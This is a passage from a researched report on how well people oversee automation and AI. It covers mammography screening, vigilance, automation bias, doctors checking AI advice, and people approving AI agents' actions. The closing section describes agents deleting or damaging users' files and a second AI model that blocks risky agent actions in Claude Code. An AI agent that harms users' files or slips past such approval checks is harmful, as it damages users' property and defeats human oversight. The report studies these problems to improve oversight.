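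This finding is a warning sign, but it is tentative. The researchers did not randomly assign centres to introduce AI or wait, so different patients, the season or some other change could explain the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Sánchez's search found no other direct study of the question, so nobody knows whether radiologists would lose skill in the same way.

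If using AI makes radiologists worse at reading scans without it, MASAI might not have revealed this. Before each session, its radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so they did about half of their sessions without AI, which kept them in practice. A hospital that used AI for every scan would lose this accidental safeguard, but could easily restore it by setting aside some sessions for unaided reading. It could also use those sessions to measure whether its radiologists were getting worse.

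### Fewer readings, with people still deciding on recall

The trials support removing some human readings from programmes that now use two readers for every scan. One experienced radiologist can read most scans with AI support and two can read the riskiest, with people still deciding on every recall. The evidence does not yet justify letting AI clear scans by itself, but the German and Spanish results justify a randomised trial of that, with interval cancers as the main outcome. Letting AI decide on recalls has much less support.

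Even the modest change may not transfer easily to other programmes. MASAI tested one AI system on one make of mammography machine, in a programme that recalled only about 2 per cent of women. The London and Córdoba programmes recalled more than twice that share. When researchers ran Google's system on live scans at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the scans differed from the earlier ones.

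Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for such local checks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of research from 2015 to 2025, estimates an 89 per cent chance that AI working alone will rank a random scan with cancer above a random scan without it. In a new programme, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 96 per cent. The meta-analysis concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. MASAI's final results came later, but they don't undermine this conclusion because a radiologist read every scan in that trial.

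The next large test, a British trial called EDITH, will examine whether AI can replace one of the two people who read each mammogram. It started recruiting in November 2026 at the first of 30 planned sites and aims to enrol nearly 700,000 women, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

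## Watching for rare faults: luggage screeners and pilots

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist still read every scan. In other jobs, the person mainly watches. A pilot monitors an autopilot that almost always works, and a luggage screener looks at thousands of harmless bags for each one that contains a weapon. Psychologists have studied such tasks since the 1940s. Their findings about watching and searching have held up much better than those about decision fatigue, but their findings about people supervising machines come from smaller and less carefully controlled experiments.

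### Mackworth's clock

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a hand move in regular steps around a clock-like dial and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

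Other laboratories soon found the same thing. In two early studies, people caught around 70 per cent of signals at first and just over 50 per cent by the end of an 80-minute or two-hour session. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. In the vast majority, people became worse at telling signals from other events, by an average of 0.73 standard deviations. A few extreme results raised that average, and the median was 0.55.

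In a more recent experiment, *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of pictures and had to respond whenever one stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. They too caught fewer of these targets as time went on.

Psychologists agree that the vigilance decrement exists but disagree about its cause. A watcher might get worse at recognising signals, demand stronger evidence before she reports one, or spend part of the time not looking. The table applies the standard model of signal detection to an imaginary watcher who initially catches 84 per cent of signals.

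| What changes during the watch | Signals caught | False alarms, as a share of harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 16% |
| She gets worse at recognising signals | 50% | 16% |
| She demands stronger evidence | 50% | 2% |
| She stops looking 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

Researchers can tell the three explanations apart only by looking at false alarms, and people in many of these experiments raise too few for that. Researchers who reviewed the evidence in the 1970s mostly thought that watchers demanded stronger evidence before reporting a fault. See and colleagues concluded that a real loss of ability was common, but the 2025 review describes new doubts about that. The answer matters to employers because a screener who demands too much evidence might respond to a reward for reporting doubtful cases, while one who has stopped looking probably needs a break.

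### When there is almost never anything to find

Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, whereas an X-ray of a bag stays on the screen until the screener moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes this difference, which is a good reason not to apply the vigilance decrement directly to luggage or mammograms. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the early experiments in 1971 and concluded that people don't miss more signals over time if the signals stay in view.

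Even so, people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that were present in either 50 per cent or 1 per cent of images. The miss rate rose from 7 per cent to 30 per cent when targets were rarer. Researchers have since found this *prevalence effect* in searches for letters, skin lesions, cancers on mammograms and hazards on the road.

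*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites tests that found the effect in professionals too, both trained radiologists and officers of the US Transportation Security Administration. Targets are also rarer in real screening than in most laboratory tests. Cancer is found in three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of targets in airport baggage well below 1 per cent.

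*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives much higher miss rates, of up to 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. These rates alone don't show how much rarity contributed, because a screener can also miss a weapon because it is well hidden.

When targets are rare, people say "nothing there" sooner and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Eye-tracking studies show that people also look at fewer of the objects in each image.

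Part of this is what a sensible searcher would do. Suppose a screener wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half of all bags contain a weapon, she should stop any bag whose X-ray looks more like that of a bag with a weapon than one without. If only one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, she should stop a bag only when a bag with a weapon is at least 99 times as likely to produce its X-ray as a bag without one. A screener as able as the watcher in the table would then catch about 10 per cent of weapons instead of 84 per cent.

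An airport doesn't want its screeners to minimise the total number of mistakes, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag needlessly. If the airport counts a miss as 99 times as bad, a screener should return to her original standard, catching 84 per cent of bombs and stopping 16 per cent of harmless bags. A high miss rate may therefore reflect what an employer rewards as well as the limits of human attention.

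### Adding test images

One remedy is to make targets more common. An airport can superimpose a picture of a gun on the X-ray of a real bag, then tell the screener whether she caught it. The airport would have to add one test image for every nine ordinary ones to raise the share of images with a target from almost nothing to 10 per cent.

The results have been modest. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets: adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

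Test images also measure the reviewer's catch rate. About 60 are enough to estimate a catch rate near 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points. They have to be as hard to spot as real threats, though, since people catch easy errors more often than hard ones, as the face-matching volunteers did.

### An imperfect aid in the cockpit

Unlike luggage screeners, pilots often have a machine that is supposed to alert them to a problem. In a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the pilots did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

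Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested pilots of planes with computerised cockpits. Experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation failed to flag (omission errors), so expertise may not protect against such errors when people rely on a machine to alert them.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched a map and four gauges, as described in Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It gave the right prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. The researchers told these students that the aid could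 be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

On average, aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while unaided students missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The table shows how many events each group handled correctly.

| Events | Aided students | Unaided students |
|---|---|---|
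| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent or wrong (12) | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided group did better over all 100 events. According to the abstract of the published paper, the unaided group outperformed the aided one, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. People who cite the experiment as proof that automation makes people worse are relying on those 12 events.

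Acting alone, the aid would have handled 88 events correctly, so adding a student gained less than one event in a hundred. The students made up for nearly half of the aid's failures but mishandled about 6 per cent of the events it got right. At those rates, they would have made the results worse if the aid had failed on fewer than about 11 events in a hundred. This calculation counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit one missed engine fire would matter more than many missed radio calls.

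In a second experiment on the same simulator, Skitka looked for ways to reduce these errors. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and on average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no difference, although the co-pilots also had a stack of multiplication problems to work through. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but didn't affect the number of events they missed.

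### Complacency or a sensible division of attention

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied what makes people stop checking a machine. They tested 24 adults for two hours each on a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected most of the faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and participants had to catch the ones the software missed.

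For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 for some and nine for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine. People with the changing software soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with the steady software continued to catch far fewer. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped working. The people used to steady software then improved, but they never caught up with the others.

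Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the finding in 1993 as the first evidence that complacency affects performance. They also found that people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, which suggests that the problem came from dividing attention between tasks. But divided attention can't fully explain automation bias, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people also follow machines too readily when they have only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

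Whether the people with steady software did anything wrong is debatable. We can't call them complacent without knowing how much checking the software's reliability warranted. The researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated, though they added that the software was fallible and needed supervision. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant had to look at the gauges at least 60 times in ten minutes to be sure of catching every one, and in some cases there were only two to find. A participant who also had to steer the plane could reasonably decide to look less often.

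But the two groups steered and managed fuel equally well, so the extra checking by the group whose software changed didn't noticeably hurt their performance on those tasks. The other group could probably have checked more without doing worse, but they had no easy way of knowing that.

Alberdi argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because it encourages organisations to respond with training even though these errors have several causes. Jovchevski and colleagues make a related distinction between people who never consult the contrary evidence and people who see it and follow the machine anyway. They give the example of the US Patriot missile system, which fired on two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three crew members. The operators accepted its automated threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. A more visible gauge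 might help a pilot who never looked at it, but it would have done little for those operators.

### How strong the automation experiments are

The founding experiments on automation bias also look fragile by the standards that weakened the claims about tired judges and nurses. They were small and were run before preregistration was common in psychology. Many of the participants were students in simulators, where a mistake harmed nobody. Skitka describes the main effects as repeatedly replicated, but the replications she refers to came largely from her own group and its collaborators.

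Later researchers have mostly tested the same ideas on new tasks instead of repeating the original experiments. For example, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, looked for both kinds of error in computerised prescribing. Studies like this make it more likely that automation bias is real and not a quirk of one simulator. They are less useful for checking the size of the original effects, because the tasks, machines and ways of counting errors differ between studies.

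The definitions are also loose. Parasuraman and colleagues conceded in 1992 that complacency "remains poorly defined". In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reported that researchers still disagreed about whether complacency and automation bias were different. Romeo and Conti treated the two as the same for simplicity. If one study counts a missed glance at a gauge and another counts a wrong diagnosis, their results are hard to combine.

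Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total, an average of about 565 each. The newer studies therefore tend to be much larger. But the review included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so we can't use it to judge whether people more often trust machines too much or too little.

The best-known estimate of the size of the effect comes from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 papers selected from 13,821. It found that wrong advice from medical decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26 per cent. If doctors working alone would get 20 per cent of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25 per cent.

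The figure also applies only to cases where the software is wrong. If it is wrong in one case in ten, the harm averages about half a percentage point across all cases, and correct advice needs to reduce errors in the other nine by only about 0.6 points to offset that. Goddard and colleagues note that most studies found the software improved decisions overall.

The direction of the effect is fairly well established, because people have followed wrong advice or missed unannounced problems in many different settings. Its size is uncertain, so an organisation can't apply a catch rate from these experiments to its own reviewers.

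### As faults become rarer

As a machine improves, its faults become rarer, and research on the prevalence effect suggests that the person watching it will become less likely to notice each one. The automation experiments are less clear. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference between people whose software consistently missed two faults per block and those whose software consistently missed seven. But each group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

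Even if a reviewer notices a smaller share of faults when they are rare, she can still miss fewer in total. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, a person checking 1,000 cases would miss 35 of 500 faults if half the cases were faulty, and three of ten if only 1 per cent were. In the second situation, removing her would let the other seven faults through as well. If both kinds of error were equally serious, the machine would do better without her only if she spoiled more than seven of the 990 correct results.

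The evidence is a good reason not to give people jobs that consist only of watching, but it doesn't by itself show that the work is safer without people watching. Breaks and interruptions helped Mackworth's participants, and an employer can try them cheaply before deciding that a human watcher is useless.

Another option is for the person to take the task back regularly. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this with another 24 adults. Eighteen did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one to the software for ten minutes and then took it back, repeating this four times. The other six had no automation. Handing over a task generally helped people do the remaining ones better, although the benefit faded with practice, and their performance showed no lasting drop after they took it back. While the software was in control, they reported only 25 to 50 per cent of the small irregularities in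 its work. The researchers asked about these only at the end of some blocks, so people may have noticed others that they never reported.

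## Doctors and others checking AI advice

Recent trials show that doctors catch some of an AI's mistakes but adopt others, and that they sometimes reject correct advice. One might expect doctors to catch more mistakes than the people in the simulator experiments did, because doctors can give a case their full attention and usually have years of training. In most of those experiments, people had to steer or manage fuel while they monitored the software.

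### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI begins to fail. Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from what they believed was a diagnostic AI. They read that it had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of ten, then five, and finally none. In the last block, the picture of the sound came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that something had broken.

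Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Half of the participants also gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not fall significantly, so harder recordings don't explain the decline.

In the first block, participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. To score 81 per cent with an AI that was 90 per cent accurate, they must have changed at least 9 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, even if they caught none of its errors. In the two middle blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so their 58 per cent accuracy was also the share of errors they caught. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, since half of the recordings were abnormal.

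Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system. This is partly because the change was hard to see. A doctor doesn't know the right answers, so her main clue is how often she disagrees with the AI. Suppose she is right 80 per cent of the time and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with about three of the first ten recommendations, four of the next ten, five of the third ten and eight of the last ten. A rise from three to five could easily be chance, though eight should have stood out.

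Participants seem to have blamed themselves for some of these disagreements. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell before their trust in the AI did, although those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt their own judgement before the AI's.

Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is called *cognitive forcing*. The researchers had predicted that it would help, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who answered first scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. That gap is weak evidence that the technique backfires, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied so much that the difference is less than two standard errors.

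Calling the participants "physicians" also overstates their expertise, since 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors still practising under supervision. None of them examined a patient in the study. The AI's reliability fell in the same order for every participant, so other changes over the session could have contributed to the results. The design also can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures.

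A real diagnostic system is unlikely to start getting every case wrong. A subtler fault would do less damage per case but would be harder for one doctor to notice. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such faults because they can monitor many cases at once. The example above supports this. For one doctor with ten cases, disagreements would rise from about three to four, which is too small a change to reveal a fault, but a hospital with 1,000 cases would see them rise from about 260 to 440.

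### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give reasons along with its answer. Sánchez is concerned that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely by making the advice sound more certain than it should, but found no study that had tested this directly. There is now at least good evidence that a language model's advice can mislead doctors, as wrong ratings on mammograms misled radiologists.

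*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the others could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other doctors then scored everyone's reasoning without knowing which doctors were in which group.

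Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also made doctors 18 percentage points less likely to put the right diagnosis first.

If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points in each. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read a flawed answer.

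But a working model would not normally be wrong in half of all cases. If it made such errors in one case out of 20, the same loss would average 1.4 points per case. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap could reflect the benefit of error-free advice as well as the harm from flawed advice. The trial does not show that the training was useless, because everyone received it.

### Good advice that doctors don't use

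Doctors can also gain little from a machine that performs well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 American doctors work through written cases and randomly gave some of them access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

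The doctors who had the model got about an eighth of the possible gain, and even that could be chance. It's unclear from their scores whether they rejected good answers or asked questions that failed to produce them, and these problems would need different remedies. Later research, reviewed in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, suggests that doctors gain more when they have been trained in AI or when the model is built into the way they work.

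In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists could see the AI's advice but mostly ignored it where it mattered. They read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve according to a panel of experts. The AI flagged every severe case, some moderate ones, and no mild or normal ones. Working unaided, the cardiologists misdiagnosed severe narrowing 20.6 per cent of the time.

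With the AI's help, this rate improved only slightly, and the trial's main measure of accuracy did not improve significantly. Most of the errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, and the cardiologists still made these errors even when the AI gave the right diagnosis. They did read the scans faster and more consistently with the AI. The study had only five readers, so it is a poor guide to how often other cardiologists would reject correct advice.

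In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. The same participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. Telling them to trust the AI more might correct the first problem but make the second worse.

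Clinical studies also find both too much and too little reliance on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes over-reliance or related biases in ten of 57 studies, while others reported clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the system. Some clinicians lost trust sharply after seeing an error, even though the system was performing within its expected range, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. A count of studies can't show which failing is more common in hospitals.

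### The same mark from a colleague or an algorithm

To test whether people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine, researchers have to change only its source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers.

Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They also had a list of which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an algorithm, and teachers then gave their own mark.

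When the suggested mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague, although teachers suspicious of machines should have corrected it more. Their own marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark if they thought an algorithm had suggested the 5, and 1.38 if they thought a colleague had. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the colleague figure. When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. The interval for that result runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark to 0.41 points further away, so it doesn't rule out an effect of similar size in either direction.

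These same teachers were sceptical about AI. Their average willingness to let it grade students was about −1 on a scale from −5 to 5. So people's stated trust in AI may be a poor predictor of how well they check it.

Goulas and colleagues explain the result mainly by arguing that a harsh mark makes an algorithm seem competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm as less competent than a colleague in both scenarios. They also asked about these perceptions after the teachers had chosen a mark, so some teachers may have been justifying their choice. The effect looked larger among teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

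The suggested mark influenced teachers more than whether it was labelled as coming from AI or a colleague. Harsh suggestions were three points below the fair mark, and teachers corrected only about half of that error even when they believed the suggestion was a colleague's. Some teachers may have disagreed that one correct answer out of five deserves a 2, or that four deserve an 8, but allowing for a one-point difference in the fair mark didn't change the comparison between labels. Much of what looks like deference to AI here would also happen with a human first marker. A school could avoid it by hiding the suggested mark until the teacher has given her own, although the heart-sound trial shows that people may still abandon their own answer after seeing a suggestion.

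### Better than the human, or better than both

The results so far differ because the machines, people and tasks differ. In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people using AI performed worse on average than either the human alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher.

The table shows why this is not the same as asking whether AI helps people. The figures are imaginary percentages of cases decided correctly.

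| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Compared with the human | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 86 | +6 | −4 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 77 | −3 | −3 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 84 | +4 | +4 |

In task A, the AI helps the person, but the AI alone would be more accurate than the two together. In task B, the person would be more accurate without the AI. Both count as losses in the meta-analysis, although accuracy alone would favour removing the human in task A and the AI in task B. The combination is more accurate than either alone only in task C.

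The heart-sound trial put the same participants in both situations. In the first block, the AI alone was the most accurate, as in task A. Once the AI became less reliable, unaided people were the most accurate, as in task B. A hospital that removed its doctors because of the first block's results would have been at serious risk of error in the last block.

The average loss in the meta-analysis came from tasks that involved making a decision, as most reviewing does. Results were better on tasks that involved creating something. Where the person was better at the task than the machine, as in task C, the two together did better than either alone, perhaps partly because someone who is good at a task can recognise more of the machine's errors.

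Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone is slightly biased against the combination. Even if the person and the machine are equally good, one will score higher by luck in a small experiment, and the combination has to match that score. This bias can't explain the large differences between tasks, but it is another reason not to treat a small average loss as proof that teamwork fails.

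*AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams* reports a later randomised experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published social science findings. Teams that used ChatGPT as a tool did better than teams in which it led the work with minimal human oversight, but no better than teams without AI. ChatGPT keeps improving, so a repeat could well produce different results.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that participants usually had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

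| What participants received | Human with AI, compared with the better of the two (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The table shows only one clear result, a loss when people saw the AI's explanations and never learned whether they were right. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people who get no feedback can't discover that. Where explanations were available, results were about 0.6 standard deviations better with feedback, though the interval for that difference extends to zero. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered without explanations.

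None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and the ones that provided it may have used easier tasks or more suitable machines. The re-analysis is therefore a good reason to run a randomized experiment, but it does not establish that feedback turns losses into gains. It does weaken any claim that people cannot work well with AI, because most of the evidence comes from people who had little chance to learn how.

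Many real reviewers also lack the opportunity to learn from prompt feedback. A bail judge never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved, and a radiologist may wait years to learn about a missed cancer. An employer could provide quicker feedback by inserting cases with known answers, as airports do when they add images of weapons to baggage scans.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

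The simplest remedy is to warn reviewers that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type.

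The first experiment divided 175 students into three groups. Those who read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time misclassified 13 per cent of the samples on which it was wrong. The figure was 20 per cent for those who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and 29 per cent for those who read nothing about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. That goes further than their data, because the groups given those two messages did not differ significantly. The clearest difference was between the students told about the errors and those told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted task.

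A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes worked somewhat better in the second experiment, which had 198 volunteers. Those who read it misclassified about 17 per cent of the problem samples, while the others misclassified about 30 per cent. After the AI was switched off, the figures were about 14 and 28 per cent, so the warning also reduced how often people repeated the AI's mistake on their own.

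The third experiment added a group who worked without AI throughout. On the samples where the AI was wrong, even people who had read the warning made more errors than this group, so the warning reduced the harm from bad advice but didn't remove it. The task was much easier than medicine, because anyone who looked carefully could see the answer. In Skitka's simulator, where people had more to do, telling them to verify the instructions made no difference.

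Making reviewers accountable for the outcome is a common proposal, but these experiments provide only indirect evidence for it. In the grading experiment, teachers who saw the algorithm as responsible for its decision tended to leave more of its harsh mark in place. That fits the finding that Kentucky judges granted bail on easier terms when they could place some of the blame on an official recommendation. Neither study varied how accountable the reviewers were, so neither shows that greater accountability would improve their checking. Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share responsibility with doctors. This could lead to better monitoring of the software, but it could also give doctors another reason to accept its advice.

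Showing reviewers how uncertain the AI is has produced mixed results. In the meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence did not, on average, make the human and AI together perform better than the better of the two alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging trial. In it, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

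The ratings came from three other language models, so they gave the doctors a second opinion as well as a measure of uncertainty. The researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were unlikely to share them. But when a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make the same one and give it a green light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped.

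In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors assessed an AI's outlines of infected areas on spinal scans. When they could also see where the AI was uncertain, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and their average review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. These measures don't show whether the uncertainty display improved checking by directing the doctors to doubtful areas or made it worse by reassuring them about outlines that were wrong.

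A more radical use of uncertainty is to send people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. Suppose an AI decides 800 cases with high confidence and gets 2 per cent wrong, and decides another 200 with low confidence and gets 30 per cent wrong. A reviewer corrects half of its errors but changes 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. With no review, there are 76 errors. If she reviews everything, there are about 84, because she introduces more errors into the high-confidence cases than she corrects. If she reviews only the low-confidence cases, there are 53.

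People in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made less effort on cases where the AI was confident, which is a further reason to divide the work this way. But the gain depends on the AI's confidence being accurate and on people catching errors in the cases left to them, which may be hard for people too. Evidence from real cases is mixed. The Spanish strategy of leaving low-risk mammograms to AI found more cancers but recalled too many women, and dividing bail cases between judge and risk score in Dane County was projected to bring almost no gain.

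An organisation that adopts such a rule still needs people to check a random sample of the confident cases. Otherwise, if the AI began to fail as the heart-sound one did but remained confident, no reviewer would see its errors.

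## People approving the actions of AI agents

Doctors who check an AI's diagnosis usually judge one answer per patient, but people who supervise AI agents may have to judge hundreds of actions in a session. An *AI agent* takes a goal from a user, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan in other software (Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*). Unlike a chatbot that explains how to clear out old files, an agent can delete them itself. Many agents therefore pause before running a command, making a purchase or changing code, and show the person the proposed action to accept or refuse.

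Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic then made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous.

### The case against approval prompts

Claude Code's users approve nearly every action it asks about. They accepted 93 per cent of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to the company's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The announcement also reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

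Prompts can also be hard to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 105 of them, failures of user review contributed to the harm. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out the sessions in which it did no damage.

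Anthropic has also measured how supervision changes with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

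This could mean that people learn to step in only when something looks wrong. But people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step instead. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, republished in The Greek Courier, 2026) adds that some users may just have been changing the default settings to suit themselves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, either because the agent needed less correction or because people checked it less.

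### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 30 would do harm. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 and a reviewer who refuses 30 at random, without reading anything, both approve 97 per cent, but the second stops only about one harmful action.

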